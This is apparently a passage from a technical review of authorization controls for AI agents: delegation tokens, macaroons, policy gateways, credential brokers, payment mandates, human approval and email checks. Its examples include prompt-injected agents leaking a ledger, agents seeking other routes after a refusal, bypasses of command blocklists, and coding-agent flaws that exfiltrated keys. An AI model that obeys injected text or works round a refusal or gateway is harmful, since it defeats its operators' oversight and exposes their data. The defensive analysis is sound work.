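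Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services was less convinced that RFC 8693 needed new mandatory rules. He regarded each handover as a risk decision for the authorization server, and thought the security guidance should be expanded. He also wanted a separate draft to standardize chains of actors. The original warning had cited a serious flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, CVE-2025-55241, as a precedent. Lombardo pointed out that the flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer they belonged to. Chiradeep conceded that the comparison was weak and narrowed his request to naming the attacks in the specification, so that developers would consider them. This narrower request seems right, because one rule may not suit every system, but developers who follow the current text get no warning that the two tokens might not belong together.

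### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

An authorization server can keep authority from growing by checking every handover. Some credentials can also do this without any call to a server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes one whose holder can add restrictions before passing it on.

Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short value called a tag. Anyone with the key can recompute the tag, but recovering the key from the tag is infeasible.

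Suppose the supplier's delivery system issues a macaroon that lets Alice's company read the records of its own deliveries. The system chooses an identifier, id, and a secret root key, K, and computes:

T₀ = HMAC(K, id)

It gives id and T₀ to Alice's agent. The agent wants the research agent to see only one delivery, so it uses T₀ as the key for a new tag:

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "invoice = 1047")

It sends the research agent id, the restriction and T₁, but keeps T₀ to itself. The research agent adds a time limit in the same way:

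T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "time < 10:05")

The supplier's agent receives id, both restrictions and T₂, and presents them to the delivery system. The system uses id to find K, recomputes all three tags in order and compares the last with T₂. If they match, it checks the restrictions against the request. A request for invoice 1047 at 10:02 passes, but one for invoice 1048 fails.

Adding a restriction takes only the latest tag, which every holder has. To remove the time limit, the supplier's agent would need T₁, which was the key used to compute T₂, and HMAC doesn't reveal its key. If the agent deletes the words "time < 10:05" and sends T₂, the delivery system will compute T₁ as the last tag and find that it doesn't match T₂. If the agent adds "invoice = 1048", the macaroon will permit nothing, because every restriction has to hold and no invoice is both 1047 and 1048.

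However, the research agent still has T₁ and can make another version without the time limit. A restriction binds only those who receive the macaroon after someone has added it. If Alice's agent sent T₀ by mistake, the research agent could also ignore the one-invoice limit. López-Alt (2013) formally studied the cryptography in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues credit her with complete security proofs for three constructions.

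A macaroon is a bearer credential, but a restriction can require proof from another service. Alice's agent could add the condition that her company's login service has authenticated the research agent. Alice's agent would create a new key and put two encrypted copies in the macaroon, one for the delivery system and one, along with the condition, for the login service. The research agent sends the login service the copy meant for it. If the condition holds, the login service uses the key to make a second macaroon, which serves as proof and might be valid for only seconds. The delivery system decrypts its own copy of the key to verify the proof, so it needs no relationship with the login service.

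Without such a condition, the tags show that authority narrowed but not who narrowed it, because any holder could have added the time limit. A nested `act` claim, by contrast, lists the agents but not their limits.

Another weakness, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge, is that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. Verification requires K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon with any restrictions or none. This works when the delivery system checks its own macaroon, but the supplier's agent can't check the one it received, and the supplier couldn't verify a macaroon that Alice's company had issued.

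Biscuit, a token format inspired by macaroons, replaces the shared root key with signatures. The issuer uses its root secret key to sign a first block, which states the basic rights, together with a public key for the next block. The holder has the matching secret key and uses it to sign a block of restrictions, which includes a public key for the block after that. Anyone with the issuer's root public key can check every signature in order but can't create a token from scratch. If somebody changes or removes a block, the check fails.

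A later block in a Biscuit token might contain a false statement such as "this token also permits writing". The statement has no effect because Biscuit evaluates the service's access rules in the context of the first block. In an example from Biscuit's documentation, a token with four rights is 249 bytes, and restricting it to reading one file increases it to 385. Biscuit doesn't authenticate anyone, and cancelling a token before it expires requires a separate record.

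Macaroons and Biscuit both exist as working software, though adoption of macaroons seems modest. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post from the hosting company Fly.io, describes them as "more talked about than implemented". Madden (2024), in *Macaroons*, gives the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them, but also shows how they can carry OAuth's scope, audience and expiry fields as restrictions. Biscuit has a specification and a reference implementation, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit*, and reached version 6.0.0 in June 2025.

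### Fixing the details of one transaction

A request from Alice's agent may pass through many small services inside her company. If each service passes only the instruction to the next, a compromised one could replace invoice 1047 with invoice 1048. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that preserves the user's identity, the workload's identity and the authorization context throughout the sequence of calls.

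A company service would issue a short-lived signed token for Alice's request, recording that she asked, through her agent, to read invoice 1047. Each service passes the token on with the call and can compare it with the work it receives. A compromised service could still misuse the token while it is valid, but it couldn't change the invoice number without invalidating the signature. Signed payment mandates work similarly for purchases.

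The working group has reached consensus on this draft and plans to submit it for the IETF's final review in December 2026, according to the status page for Tulshibagwale and colleagues' July revision. A separate proposal, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), extends the design to agents but does not have a working group's backing. Its April text on the IETF site adds one field for the agent that performs the action and another for the person or system that started it. An agent working independently may leave out the second field, so a service would have to decide whether to accept a request with no person behind it.

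Transaction tokens work within one trust domain. They could cover Alice's agent and the research agent, but not the supplier's systems.

### Crossing into another company

The research agent next needs a token that the supplier accepts. IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) describes how to get one. As when Alice's agent reached the expenses service, the research agent exchanges its token at its own company's server for one that it can present to the supplier's authorization server. According to the IETF record, the last call for comments on the draft as a proposed standard ran from 27 April to 11 May 2026.

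The supplier's server still has to trust the server at Alice's company. It can verify that server's signature but, as Chiradeep noted, not whether the server compared the two tokens before an earlier exchange. A server that skips this comparison can mislead servers later in the chain, even if they do their own checks carefully.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out requirements under which the supplier should be able to verify the whole chain even if it has no agreement with Alice's company for this interaction, and without contacting her company during the request. Such a call would add delay, fail whenever her company's server was down, and reveal to the company when and where its agents used their authority.

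Reece distinguishes obtaining another company's public key from establishing that the key belongs to that company. Software can automate the first task, but somebody has to make an initial judgement for the second, as with the key that signs a supplier's Agent Card. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly need to make that judgement only once, because the old key can sign each new one.

The rule that authority may only narrow is also harder to apply between companies. Alice's company is allowed to see the record of its delivery, but the supplier's agent may have to search a database of every customer's deliveries to find it. According to draft minutes from the IETF (2026), Justin Richer said at a July meeting that attenuation is often an expansion of rights within a limited scope. Here the supplier's agent adds its own access to the database and should use it only for invoice 1047.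 A service that required each step's permissions to be a subset of the previous step's would reject this legitimate request, but accepting it without further checks would risk a confused deputy. Reece's answer is the earlier rule that the agent's authority and the person's rights must both cover the action.

Even a verified chain has limits. Reece excludes prompt injection from his requirements and assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the data. If the research agent had Alice's password for the supplier's website, it could log in as her and bypass all the chain's restrictions.

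### Withdrawing authority

Suppose Alice learns at 09:42 that an attacker controls the research agent, and she withdraws her permission. As with a single exchange, tokens that agents already hold may keep working until they expire. If she acts at a random point in a token's life, the token has half its lifetime left on average.

| | 5-minute token | 60-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure after withdrawal | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
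| Longest exposure, one token | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Longest exposure, three tokens obtained in turn | 15 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Longest exposure if services check for withdrawals every minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Tokens one agent needs for an eight-hour task | 96 | 8 |

At 20 requests a minute, an attacker could make an average of 50 requests before a 5-minute token expires and 600 before a 60-minute token expires.

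The figures for three tokens assume that the servers along the chain are not notified of the withdrawal. The first agent exchanges its token just before it expires and gets a new one with a full lifetime, and the next agent does the same. A server can prevent this by never issuing a token that expires later than the one it replaces. Macaroons enforce this limit automatically, because nobody further along the chain can remove an earlier time limit.

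Short token lifetimes put more load on the authorization server and make its outages more disruptive. If the server is down for ten minutes, every agent using 5-minute tokens will lose access, compared with about one in six agents using 60-minute tokens issued at random times.

The alternative is to tell services about withdrawals. Lombardo lists three existing mechanisms in his reply to Chiradeep:

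- **Token introspection:** the service asks the authorization server whether a token is still valid. Asking at every request leaves almost no exposure but requires the call that Reece wants to avoid.
- **Status List:** the server publishes a signed list of token statuses, which services download from time to time. Downloading it every minute gives the one-minute limit in the table.
- **Shared Signals Framework:** the server notifies services when something changes.

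A list that services download every ten minutes would add nothing for a token that lasts five minutes. Services also need a rule for when the list stops arriving, and Reece wants them to refuse requests once their copy is older than a set limit. It makes sense to combine these signals with a short token lifetime, which works even if nobody notices the problem.

Renewal can undermine both measures. If the server accepts a refresh token without checking whether Alice has withdrawn her permission, an agent she has cut off can keep getting new access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect that a token exchange will typically not issue a refresh token, though they allow it for work that continues while the user is away. Long-running agents are likely to need that exception. According to the IETF minutes, Pamela Dingle told the July meeting that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard,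 especially if the agent is no longer available.

### Whether any standard verifies the whole chain

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources for *AI Identity* and concluded in April that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain verify the path back to the original person. Their reasons were that no widely deployed token format carries a cryptographically verifiable chain and that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one company's token says `invoices:read` and another's says `billing.view`, software can't determine mechanically whether the second permission is wider.

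Several newer drafts address the missing format. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed adding an ordered list of delegation records alongside the `act` claim. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues), from the same month, defines six versions of a chain. The versions differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether they declare or verify it. Disclosure matters because the supplier could see from a full chain which agents Alice's company uses.

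*OAuth Authz Request Delegation Chain* (IETF, 2026), an individual proposal from August, has an authorization server or broker sign each step. A digest links each record to the previous one, so nobody can drop or replace a step unnoticed. The server that issues the final token checks the path first. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), an experimental draft from April, would add signed evidence of earlier steps to McGuinness's actor profile.

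Signed records may not prevent a false chain. If only the delegating agent signs, an attacker who controls the research agent can sign a record that it passed Alice's task to the payroll agent. Investigators would at least have the research agent's signature on the false record. To stop the attack, the payroll agent would also have to sign its acceptance, as Lampson and colleagues required in 1992, or the authorization server would have to refuse the handover. The policy for refusing handovers is still open, and IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), McGuinness's earlier draft, leaves the rules on who may act for whom to each deployment.

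The claim by Otsuka and colleagues therefore still seems correct. The newer formats are proposals without IETF endorsement, and they don't give companies a common vocabulary for permissions. According to the IETF minutes, Stephen Farrell objected in July that agents would have to pass around very complicated authorization information, and that nobody had produced a proof of concept for handling it safely. In August, Reece still found no widely deployed mechanism that met his requirements.

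But the claim is about standards that work for every service along the chain. Within one company, an authorization server can already check each handover, keep its own record and limit the lifetime of every token. The supplier has fewer options. It can treat Alice's company as the customer, give that company access only to its own deliveries, and rely on a contract to hold the company responsible for the agents it uses.

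## Enforcing limits outside the agent

A delegation chain can show whose authority a request carries, but not whether that person wants the action. Keeping Alice's agent from mailing the supplier ledger to the stranger requires a program outside the agent that examines the action and can refuse it.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such programs is over fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a malicious user could already log in and run programs of his own, so the defence had to control what those programs could reach. He proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

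- **It is always invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- **Nobody can tamper with it.**
- **It is small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for basic work such as input and output, and the hardware suspended the memory check while most of the operating system ran. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Attackers hired to test the system had also broken into it several times.

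The reference monitor depends on other systems to authenticate users, and for agents the identity checks described earlier do this. The model then takes the place of the malicious user's program, since it can request any action its tools allow and a stranger's text can influence which action it requests. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed on this assumption. The gateway's limits are meant to hold whether a bad request comes from an attack, a model's mistake or an ordinary attempt to finish a task.

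### One message through a gateway

Suppose the company puts a gateway between Alice's agent and the mail service. A message then goes through these steps:

1. The model produces a request to send mail, and the harness passes it to the gateway with the agent's access token.
2. The gateway verifies the token and takes the identities of Alice and her agent from it, not from the message.
3. It extracts the facts that the policy needs: the mailbox, every recipient (including blind copies), the content types and any labels on attachments. It adds the number of messages the agent has sent in the last hour, from its own records.
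4. It evaluates the policy.
5. It sends exactly the message it examined, refuses it, or holds it until somebody approves it.

The policy could be written in Cedar, a language for authorization rules that Amazon developed. With invented names, the company's administrator might write:

```cedar
@id("routine-mail")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"sendMail",
  resource == Mailbox::"alice-4821"
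)
when {
  context.user == "alice-4821" &&
  ["company.example", "supplier.example"].containsAll(context.recipientDomains) &&
  ["text", "pdf"].containsAll(context.contentTypes) &&
  context.sentLastHour < 20
};

@id("ledger-stays-inside")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendMail", resource)
when { context.attachmentLabels.contains("supplier-ledger") }
unless { ["company.example"].containsAll(context.recipientDomains) };
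```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule covers, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Suppose the agent tries to send two messages, a question to the supplier about the missing chairs and the ledger to the stranger:

| | Question about invoice 1047 | Ledger to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient domain | supplier.example | outside.example |
| Content types | text | text, pdf |
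| Attachment label | none | supplier-ledger |
| Sent in the last hour | 3 | 4 |
| `routine-mail` | Matches | Doesn't match |
| `ledger-stays-inside` | Doesn't match | Matches |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

Either rule alone would have stopped the ledger. Having both helps if the administrator later adds `outside.example` to the permitted domains for some other purpose, because the other rule would still block the ledger.

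Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes this as a limitation for agents, whose permissions may depend on what they did before. The gateway therefore has to count messages and pass the total to Cedar. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so to hold a message, Millstone and colleagues add a note to a `permit` rule. The note can specify an approver and a time limit, and the gateway acts on it.

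Their gateway also separates the limits set by the owner of the data from those set by whoever builds the agent:

permitted exchange = (what the credential allows) ∩ (what the data owner allows) ∩ (what the agent's policy allows)

A developer can use the agent's policy to narrow the owner's limits but not widen them. This protects the owner from a careless developer, but not from the owner's own rules if they are too broad.

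### Ways around the gateway

An agent can bypass a gateway if it has another route to the service, and common tools for building agents don't prevent this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, three frameworks for building harnesses. The frameworks check that the requested tool exists, and commonly that its arguments have the right form. By default, however, they don't compare the arguments with an authorization policy before the tool runs. For example, they would confirm that a recipient is text, but not that Alice's agent may write to that address. The protection therefore depends on each developer remembering to add this check.

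The gateway in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) shows each agent only the tools its role permits, then checks the role again when the agent calls one. The second check is needed because a model could guess a hidden tool's name, or find it in an attacker's text, and call the tool anyway.

A check can also fail because the agent acts before the check is complete. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes this flaw in early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a user opened a folder of somebody else's code, Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder, but could run code from it before the user answered.

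An agent that can run commands on its computer has many more ways to send data out. If the gateway refuses to send the ledger, the agent might upload it to a file-sharing site instead. This can happen without an attacker, because agents generally look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out in its study of software practitioners. Network egress rules, which limit the addresses a computer can contact, can close these routes by allowing the agent's computer to reach only the gateway.

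Lists of forbidden commands are much weaker. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a project that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. A list of permitted destinations seems safer, because a forgotten entry blocks legitimate work instead of letting an attack through.

The operator can protect the gateway from tampering by running it under a separate account or on another machine, where the agent can't edit its policy. An operator can also run a policy engine in the agent's own process, but this gives up some of the separation. Keeping the gateway small is harder. The Cedar policy above fits on half a page, but the code that turns each tool call into fields is also part of the monitor. If that code omitted blind-copy recipients, the agent could blind-copy the ledger to the stranger while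 the policy checked only Alice's address.

### What each limit on sending lets through

Each way of limiting an agent's mail leaves a different gap:

| Limit | What it stops | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Mail that Alice hasn't sent herself | A harmful draft that she sends without noticing the problem |
| Recipient list | Mail to strangers | Confidential information sent to a permitted recipient |
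| Content rule | Forbidden file types and labelled files | The same information typed into the message |
| Rate limit | Large numbers of messages | A single damaging message |
| Network egress rules | Connections to other servers | Anything sent through the permitted mail service |

Suppose the supplier hides text in an email that prompts Alice's agent to include a competitor's prices in its reply. The policy allows the reply because it goes to `supplier.example`, contains only text and is the agent's fifth message that hour. Yet it may do more damage than most messages to strangers. A rule can't easily distinguish this reply from a legitimate one that also contains prices.

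Permitting every address at a domain is reasonable for a company's domain but useless for a public mail provider's, where an attacker can open an account. A rate limit should count recipients rather than messages, including everyone on a mailing list. The agent Ash sent a false accusation to its whole mailing list, and a limit of twenty messages an hour would not have stopped it.

Mail services' permissions are usually too coarse to express these limits. Gmail lets a user grant permission to send mail without permission to read it, but its permission for composing drafts also covers sending, so an operator can't use it to limit an agent to drafts. In Microsoft's interface for Outlook mail, an application with `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send` can create drafts but can't send them. However, `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets it read, change and delete existing mail. Neither service's sending permission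 limits recipients, attachments or the number of messages. An operator who wants those limits has to add them elsewhere, for example by keeping the broad token in a gateway and giving the agent only a "create draft" tool.

Some newer gateways also check where an argument came from. In *AgentCap* (2026), policy writers mark the user's instruction and selected application data as trusted and retrieved text as untrusted. The gateway can then permit a payment the user requested but reject one whose recipient came from a document the agent read. This infrastructure check thus uses some of the information in Surapani and colleagues' content graph.

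*ToolFence* (2026) fixes the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted. A separate model receives only the user's task and the tool descriptions, and writes rules for each call. For a tool that sends money, the rules can set the recipient in advance or require it to come from a particular field in another tool's output. The agent can freely choose only details that don't affect authority, and it can make only a fixed number of calls.

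This would stop the stranger's request, since nothing in Alice's task mentions him. It helps less when the task depends on outside text. If Alice writes "pay the invoice that arrived this morning", the agent has to take the account number from the invoice, which an attacker may have forged. The company would have to compare the number with a supplier record that the attacker can't change.

### Credential brokers

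The IETF draft on agent authentication requires operators to keep credentials away from the model, but code that the agent runs may still be able to access credentials in the harness. Rashidi reports another flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852, that let a malicious repository send out data, including the user's Anthropic API key, before the user agreed to trust the repository. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.65.

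A credential broker is a program, separate from the agent, that holds the key to a service. The agent sends its request without the key, or with a meaningless placeholder. The broker checks where the request is going, inserts the real key, forwards the request and passes back the service's answer. An attacker who copies everything in the agent's memory therefore does not get the key. A gateway can also act as the broker. Millstone and colleagues' gateway, for example, holds the credential for the underlying service itself.

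The broker has to restrict each secret to a specific destination. Otherwise, an attacker could have the agent send a request to their own server, and the broker would add the secret to it. The broker also has to remove secrets from responses, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. It still needs a policy on what the requests may do.

### Authorization for a single payment

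Payments need tighter limits than mail because they may be irreversible. A system can authorize one particular payment instead of giving an agent a token for any payment below some amount.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with signed mandates, which record what the user authorized. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate that fixes the goods and the price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price. A digest ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction, so a merchant can't raise the price afterwards without invalidating the mandate. An intent mandate leaves the agent some choice, and text on a seller's page could still steer it towards a poor purchase that meets the conditions.

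A signature also doesn't stop someone from presenting the same mandate twice. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal by Lan and colleagues to make the protocol's mandates usable only once, because simultaneous requests could otherwise cause replays. The paper's own protocol combines single use with a reserved spending limit. It describes a design without measurements, and its writers are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment products.

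In *Provable Authority*, software writes the proposed payment in a fixed format that includes the payer, payee, account, amount and currency, then computes a digest of this record. A control system checks the digest against the company's policy and the agent's limits. If the payment passes, the system reserves the money against those limits and issues a credential for that digest. The credential lasts from seconds to minutes and works once. A program in front of the payment system then recomputes the digest from the actual instruction, uses up the credential and submits the payment. If anyone has changed the account number, the digests differ and the payment stops.

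The reservation prevents an error that a simple check misses. Blackburn and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent with a monthly limit of $25,000, of which $5,000 remains. It proposes two payments of $4,000 at the same moment. If the system only checks the balance, both payments can pass:

| Step | Check only | Check and reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Payment A checks the limit | $5,000 left: passes | $5,000 left: passes and reserves $4,000 |
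| Payment B checks the limit | $5,000 left: passes | $1,000 left: refused |
| A is paid | $1,000 left | $1,000 left |
| B is paid | $3,000 over the limit | Not paid |

Each check was correct when it ran, but the system had not recorded that the money was committed to payment A. With a reservation, the system checks the balance and reduces it in one indivisible step, so the check for payment B can't use the old balance. If payment A fails, the system returns its $4,000 to the balance.

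The system also has to handle payments whose outcome is unknown. If the connection fails after submission, the bank may or may not have received the instruction. Sending it again could pay the supplier twice, and releasing the reservation could let the agent exceed its limit. Blackburn and colleagues say the system should find out what happened to the first payment before it submits anything new.

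Message limits have the same problem. If the mail gateway reads a count of 19 for each of two simultaneous messages, it may send both and exceed the limit of 20. *AgentCap* and *ToolFence* give agents call budgets, but limits on totals are still underdeveloped, and Surapani and colleagues name them as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

Of Anderson's requirements, *Provable Authority* best meets resistance to tampering, because the model never holds the payment credentials. The company has to ensure that the check is always invoked by routing every payment through the program that recognises ChainIT's credential, since existing card and bank systems generally don't. The protocol also seems hard to verify completely, because a payment must satisfy ten conditions, several of which depend on outside sources for facts such as sanctions and company ownership. Blackburn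 and colleagues acknowledge that, even if everything works, an authorised person may be deceived into approving a fraudulent invoice.

### Asking a person

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the gateway can hold the action and ask a person. The simplest method is a button in the agent's interface, but Kasselman and colleagues say that clicking it isn't sufficient authorization. The draft requires the confirmation to lead to a grant from the authorization server. This requirement makes sense because the harness draws the button and reports the answer, so the accounting system has no independent evidence that Alice clicked it. A faulty or compromised harness could report an approval she never gave, or show her one payment and submit another.

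With out-of-band approval, Alice receives the request through a channel that the agent doesn't control. The draft suggests OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The harness asks the authorization server for permission, and the server sends a notification to an app on Alice's phone. The server issues a token only if she approves the request in the app. Kasselman and colleagues note that CIBA assumes the client begins the process, so it fits poorly when the need for approval arises partway through a task.

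The approval should cover the exact action. Blackburn and colleagues show the person the material details of a payment and attach the answer to the payment's digest, so that a later change requires new approval. The approver also needs authority of her own, and approving one payment shouldn't widen the agent's permissions for the next.

However secure the channel, people may approve requests without checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to decide. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits everything in that program, but the prompt doesn't show its contents. People mostly report things that went wrong,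 so these figures don't indicate how often approval fails in general.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw actions that went beyond what the agent should do. Those who decided on each action as it arose approved 96 of the 238 they were shown (40.3%). Asking people for approval therefore stopped more than half of these actions, which is useful but weak protection for a large payment.

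In the initial randomized sample of 94 participants, policies that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. Participants who wrote policies also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their policies referred back to them. Because the policies determined which actions they were asked about, this rate doesn't show that writing a policy makes people more lenient.

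Designers can ask for approval less often or give people more information when they ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision about a whole plan, and others that let the user correct an action's details before approving it. Approving a whole plan saves effort, but the user does it before the agent has read the material that might redirect it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that are harmless individually but not together. It proposes an interface that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. Alice might approve an email with an attachment but hesitate if the screen also showed that the agent had just copied the ledger into the attachment.

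Tools should also be careful about learning from past approvals. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, someone who keeps approving an action may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not trust the agent more than before.

### What a gateway costs

Millstone and colleagues measured the protection and the lost work. They gave agents 71 tasks on imitation versions of ServiceNow and Jira, which companies use to track work. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. In one arrangement, the prompt contained six rules for handling data. Another used the same prompt and added the researchers' gateway, which could refuse calls, narrow searches and remove confidential data from responses.

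| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the task asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed permitted work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Putting rules in the prompt lowered the rate at which agents revealed exact secrets in their final answers from 27.5% with no rules to 3.7%. But protected data reached the model almost as often, so the rules mostly changed what the agents wrote after reading it, whereas the gateway acted before the data reached the model. Some kinds of task had many more versions than others. When the researchers gave each kind equal weight, the gateway reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points instead of 57.4.

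Much of the fall from 79.1% to 60.9% came from work that the policy was meant to stop. The researchers chose tasks in which the gateway should usually intervene, and expected only five of the 71 to pass unchanged. Agents with the gateway completed those five in 90% of trials. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often a gateway would obstruct ordinary work, which is probably what a company most wants to know before installing one.

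The gateway also left some leaks, because agents could still infer all or part of a value it had removed from a response. Across all the trials that used it, four answers contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents had worked out the addresses from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field for different pieces of text and reported the number of matches, which revealed part of the contents.

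The researchers work for Redpanda, which uses a fuller version of this gateway in production, so they had an interest in a good result. They released a simplified version and reported its failures in detail. They didn't test the features for limiting totals or for resuming a message after approval.

There is less evidence on delay. The gateway made no extra calls to a model, but the researchers didn't measure how long its checks took. *Prompts Don't Protect* timed 1,000 requests for the list of permitted tools and found the delay negligible compared with a model's typical response time of half a second to 30 seconds. That test ran on one machine, without the network calls and separate policy service that a company's system might involve. When an action is held for a person's approval, which can take minutes or hours, the gateway's own speed hardly matters.

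Writing policies may well take more work than running them. Before a gateway can remove a confidential field, somebody has to describe the format of the tool's responses, and Millstone and colleagues cite a count that found such descriptions for only 234 of 1,856 tools. Each description also needs updating when the tool changes. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* uses software to translate written instructions into Cedar, which could save effort, but a person still has to check the result. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his review relied on the policy's author being honest and did not address mistakes in the policy itself. If Alice's administrator types the wrong supplier's domain into `routine-mail`, the gateway will enforce the mistake on every message.

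## Checks where messages and web requests are delivered

The gateway in front of Alice's mail service belongs to her employer. A supplier who receives mail from her agent can't configure that gateway or find out whether it exists. The supplier has to rely on delivery checks by its own mail server, phone company or website. These checks use evidence that arrives with the message or that the sender has published.

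### Email

Suppose the agent writes to the supplier about the missing chairs, using the address `alice@company.example`. The harness hands the message to the company's mail server, which sends it to the supplier's. The company has published three records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory in which computers look up information about a domain. With invented values, they are:

```text
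company.example                    v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all
oct26._domainkey.company.example   v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=(public key)
_dmarc.company.example             v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@company.example
```

The supplier's server uses one record for each of three checks:

1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework)** lists the machines that may send mail for the domain. The message comes from 192.0.2.10, which is on the list, so it passes. SPF checks the return address that the two servers exchange when they connect. Recipients rarely see this address, and it can differ from the one in the From field.
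2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail)** is a signature. The company's server signed a digest of the body and some of the header fields, including From. The supplier's server fetches the public key from the second record and finds that the signature fits.
3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance)** compares the domain in the From field with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. One match is enough, and here both match. If neither did, `p=reject` would ask the supplier's server to refuse the message.

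The results depend on which server sent the message, and not on who or what wrote it:

| Origin of the message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice types it herself | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Her agent writes it at her request | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Her agent writes it because of a stranger's hidden instruction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A thief writes it from her mail account | Pass | Pass | Pass |
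| A stranger puts her address in the From field and uses his own server | Pass, for his own domain | Pass, for his own domain | Fail |

The company's server signs every message an authorized account submits with its own key, not Alice's or her agent's. The server's log may show which program submitted the message, but the log stays inside the company.

DMARC is still valuable, because without it the stranger in the last row could write to the supplier as Alice without breaking into anything. But even with DMARC, he can register a similar domain, such as `company-accounts.example`, publish all three records for it and pass every check.

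A DKIM signature also doesn't cover the list of recipients that the servers exchange. If an attacker gets Alice's agent to send him one persuasive message, he can resend it unchanged to thousands of people, and the company's signature will still be valid. SPF can pass only for his own domain, which doesn't match the From field, but DMARC will pass because the DKIM signature's domain does.

The IETF published a revised DMARC standard on 20 May 2026, after work that began in earnest in 2019. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), RFC 9989 describes the core protocol, and two companion documents cover reports to domain owners. The draft by Herr and Levine (2025), *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, became RFC 9989 as a Proposed Standard, which moved DMARC onto the IETF's standards track.

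A receiving server now searches upwards through DNS to work out which organisation a domain such as `mail.company.example` belongs to. It used to consult a separate list of public suffixes, such as `.com` and `.co.uk`. Domain owners can also publish a policy for subdomains that don't exist, which helps against someone who invents `audit.company.example`. They can no longer ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages.

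These changes make forged domains easier to detect, but they don't help the supplier tell Alice from her agent. IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* describes a domain owner's policy as a handling preference, which receiving organisations can consider when deciding what to do with a message.

### Author and sender

Email has long had a way to show that one party sends a message for another. RFC 5322, the 2008 standard for the format of email, defines From as the author and Sender as the mailbox responsible for the actual transmission. Its example is a secretary who sends a message for somebody else. The secretary's address goes in the Sender field and the author's in the From field. Alice's agent could do the same:

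```text
From: Alice <alice@company.example>
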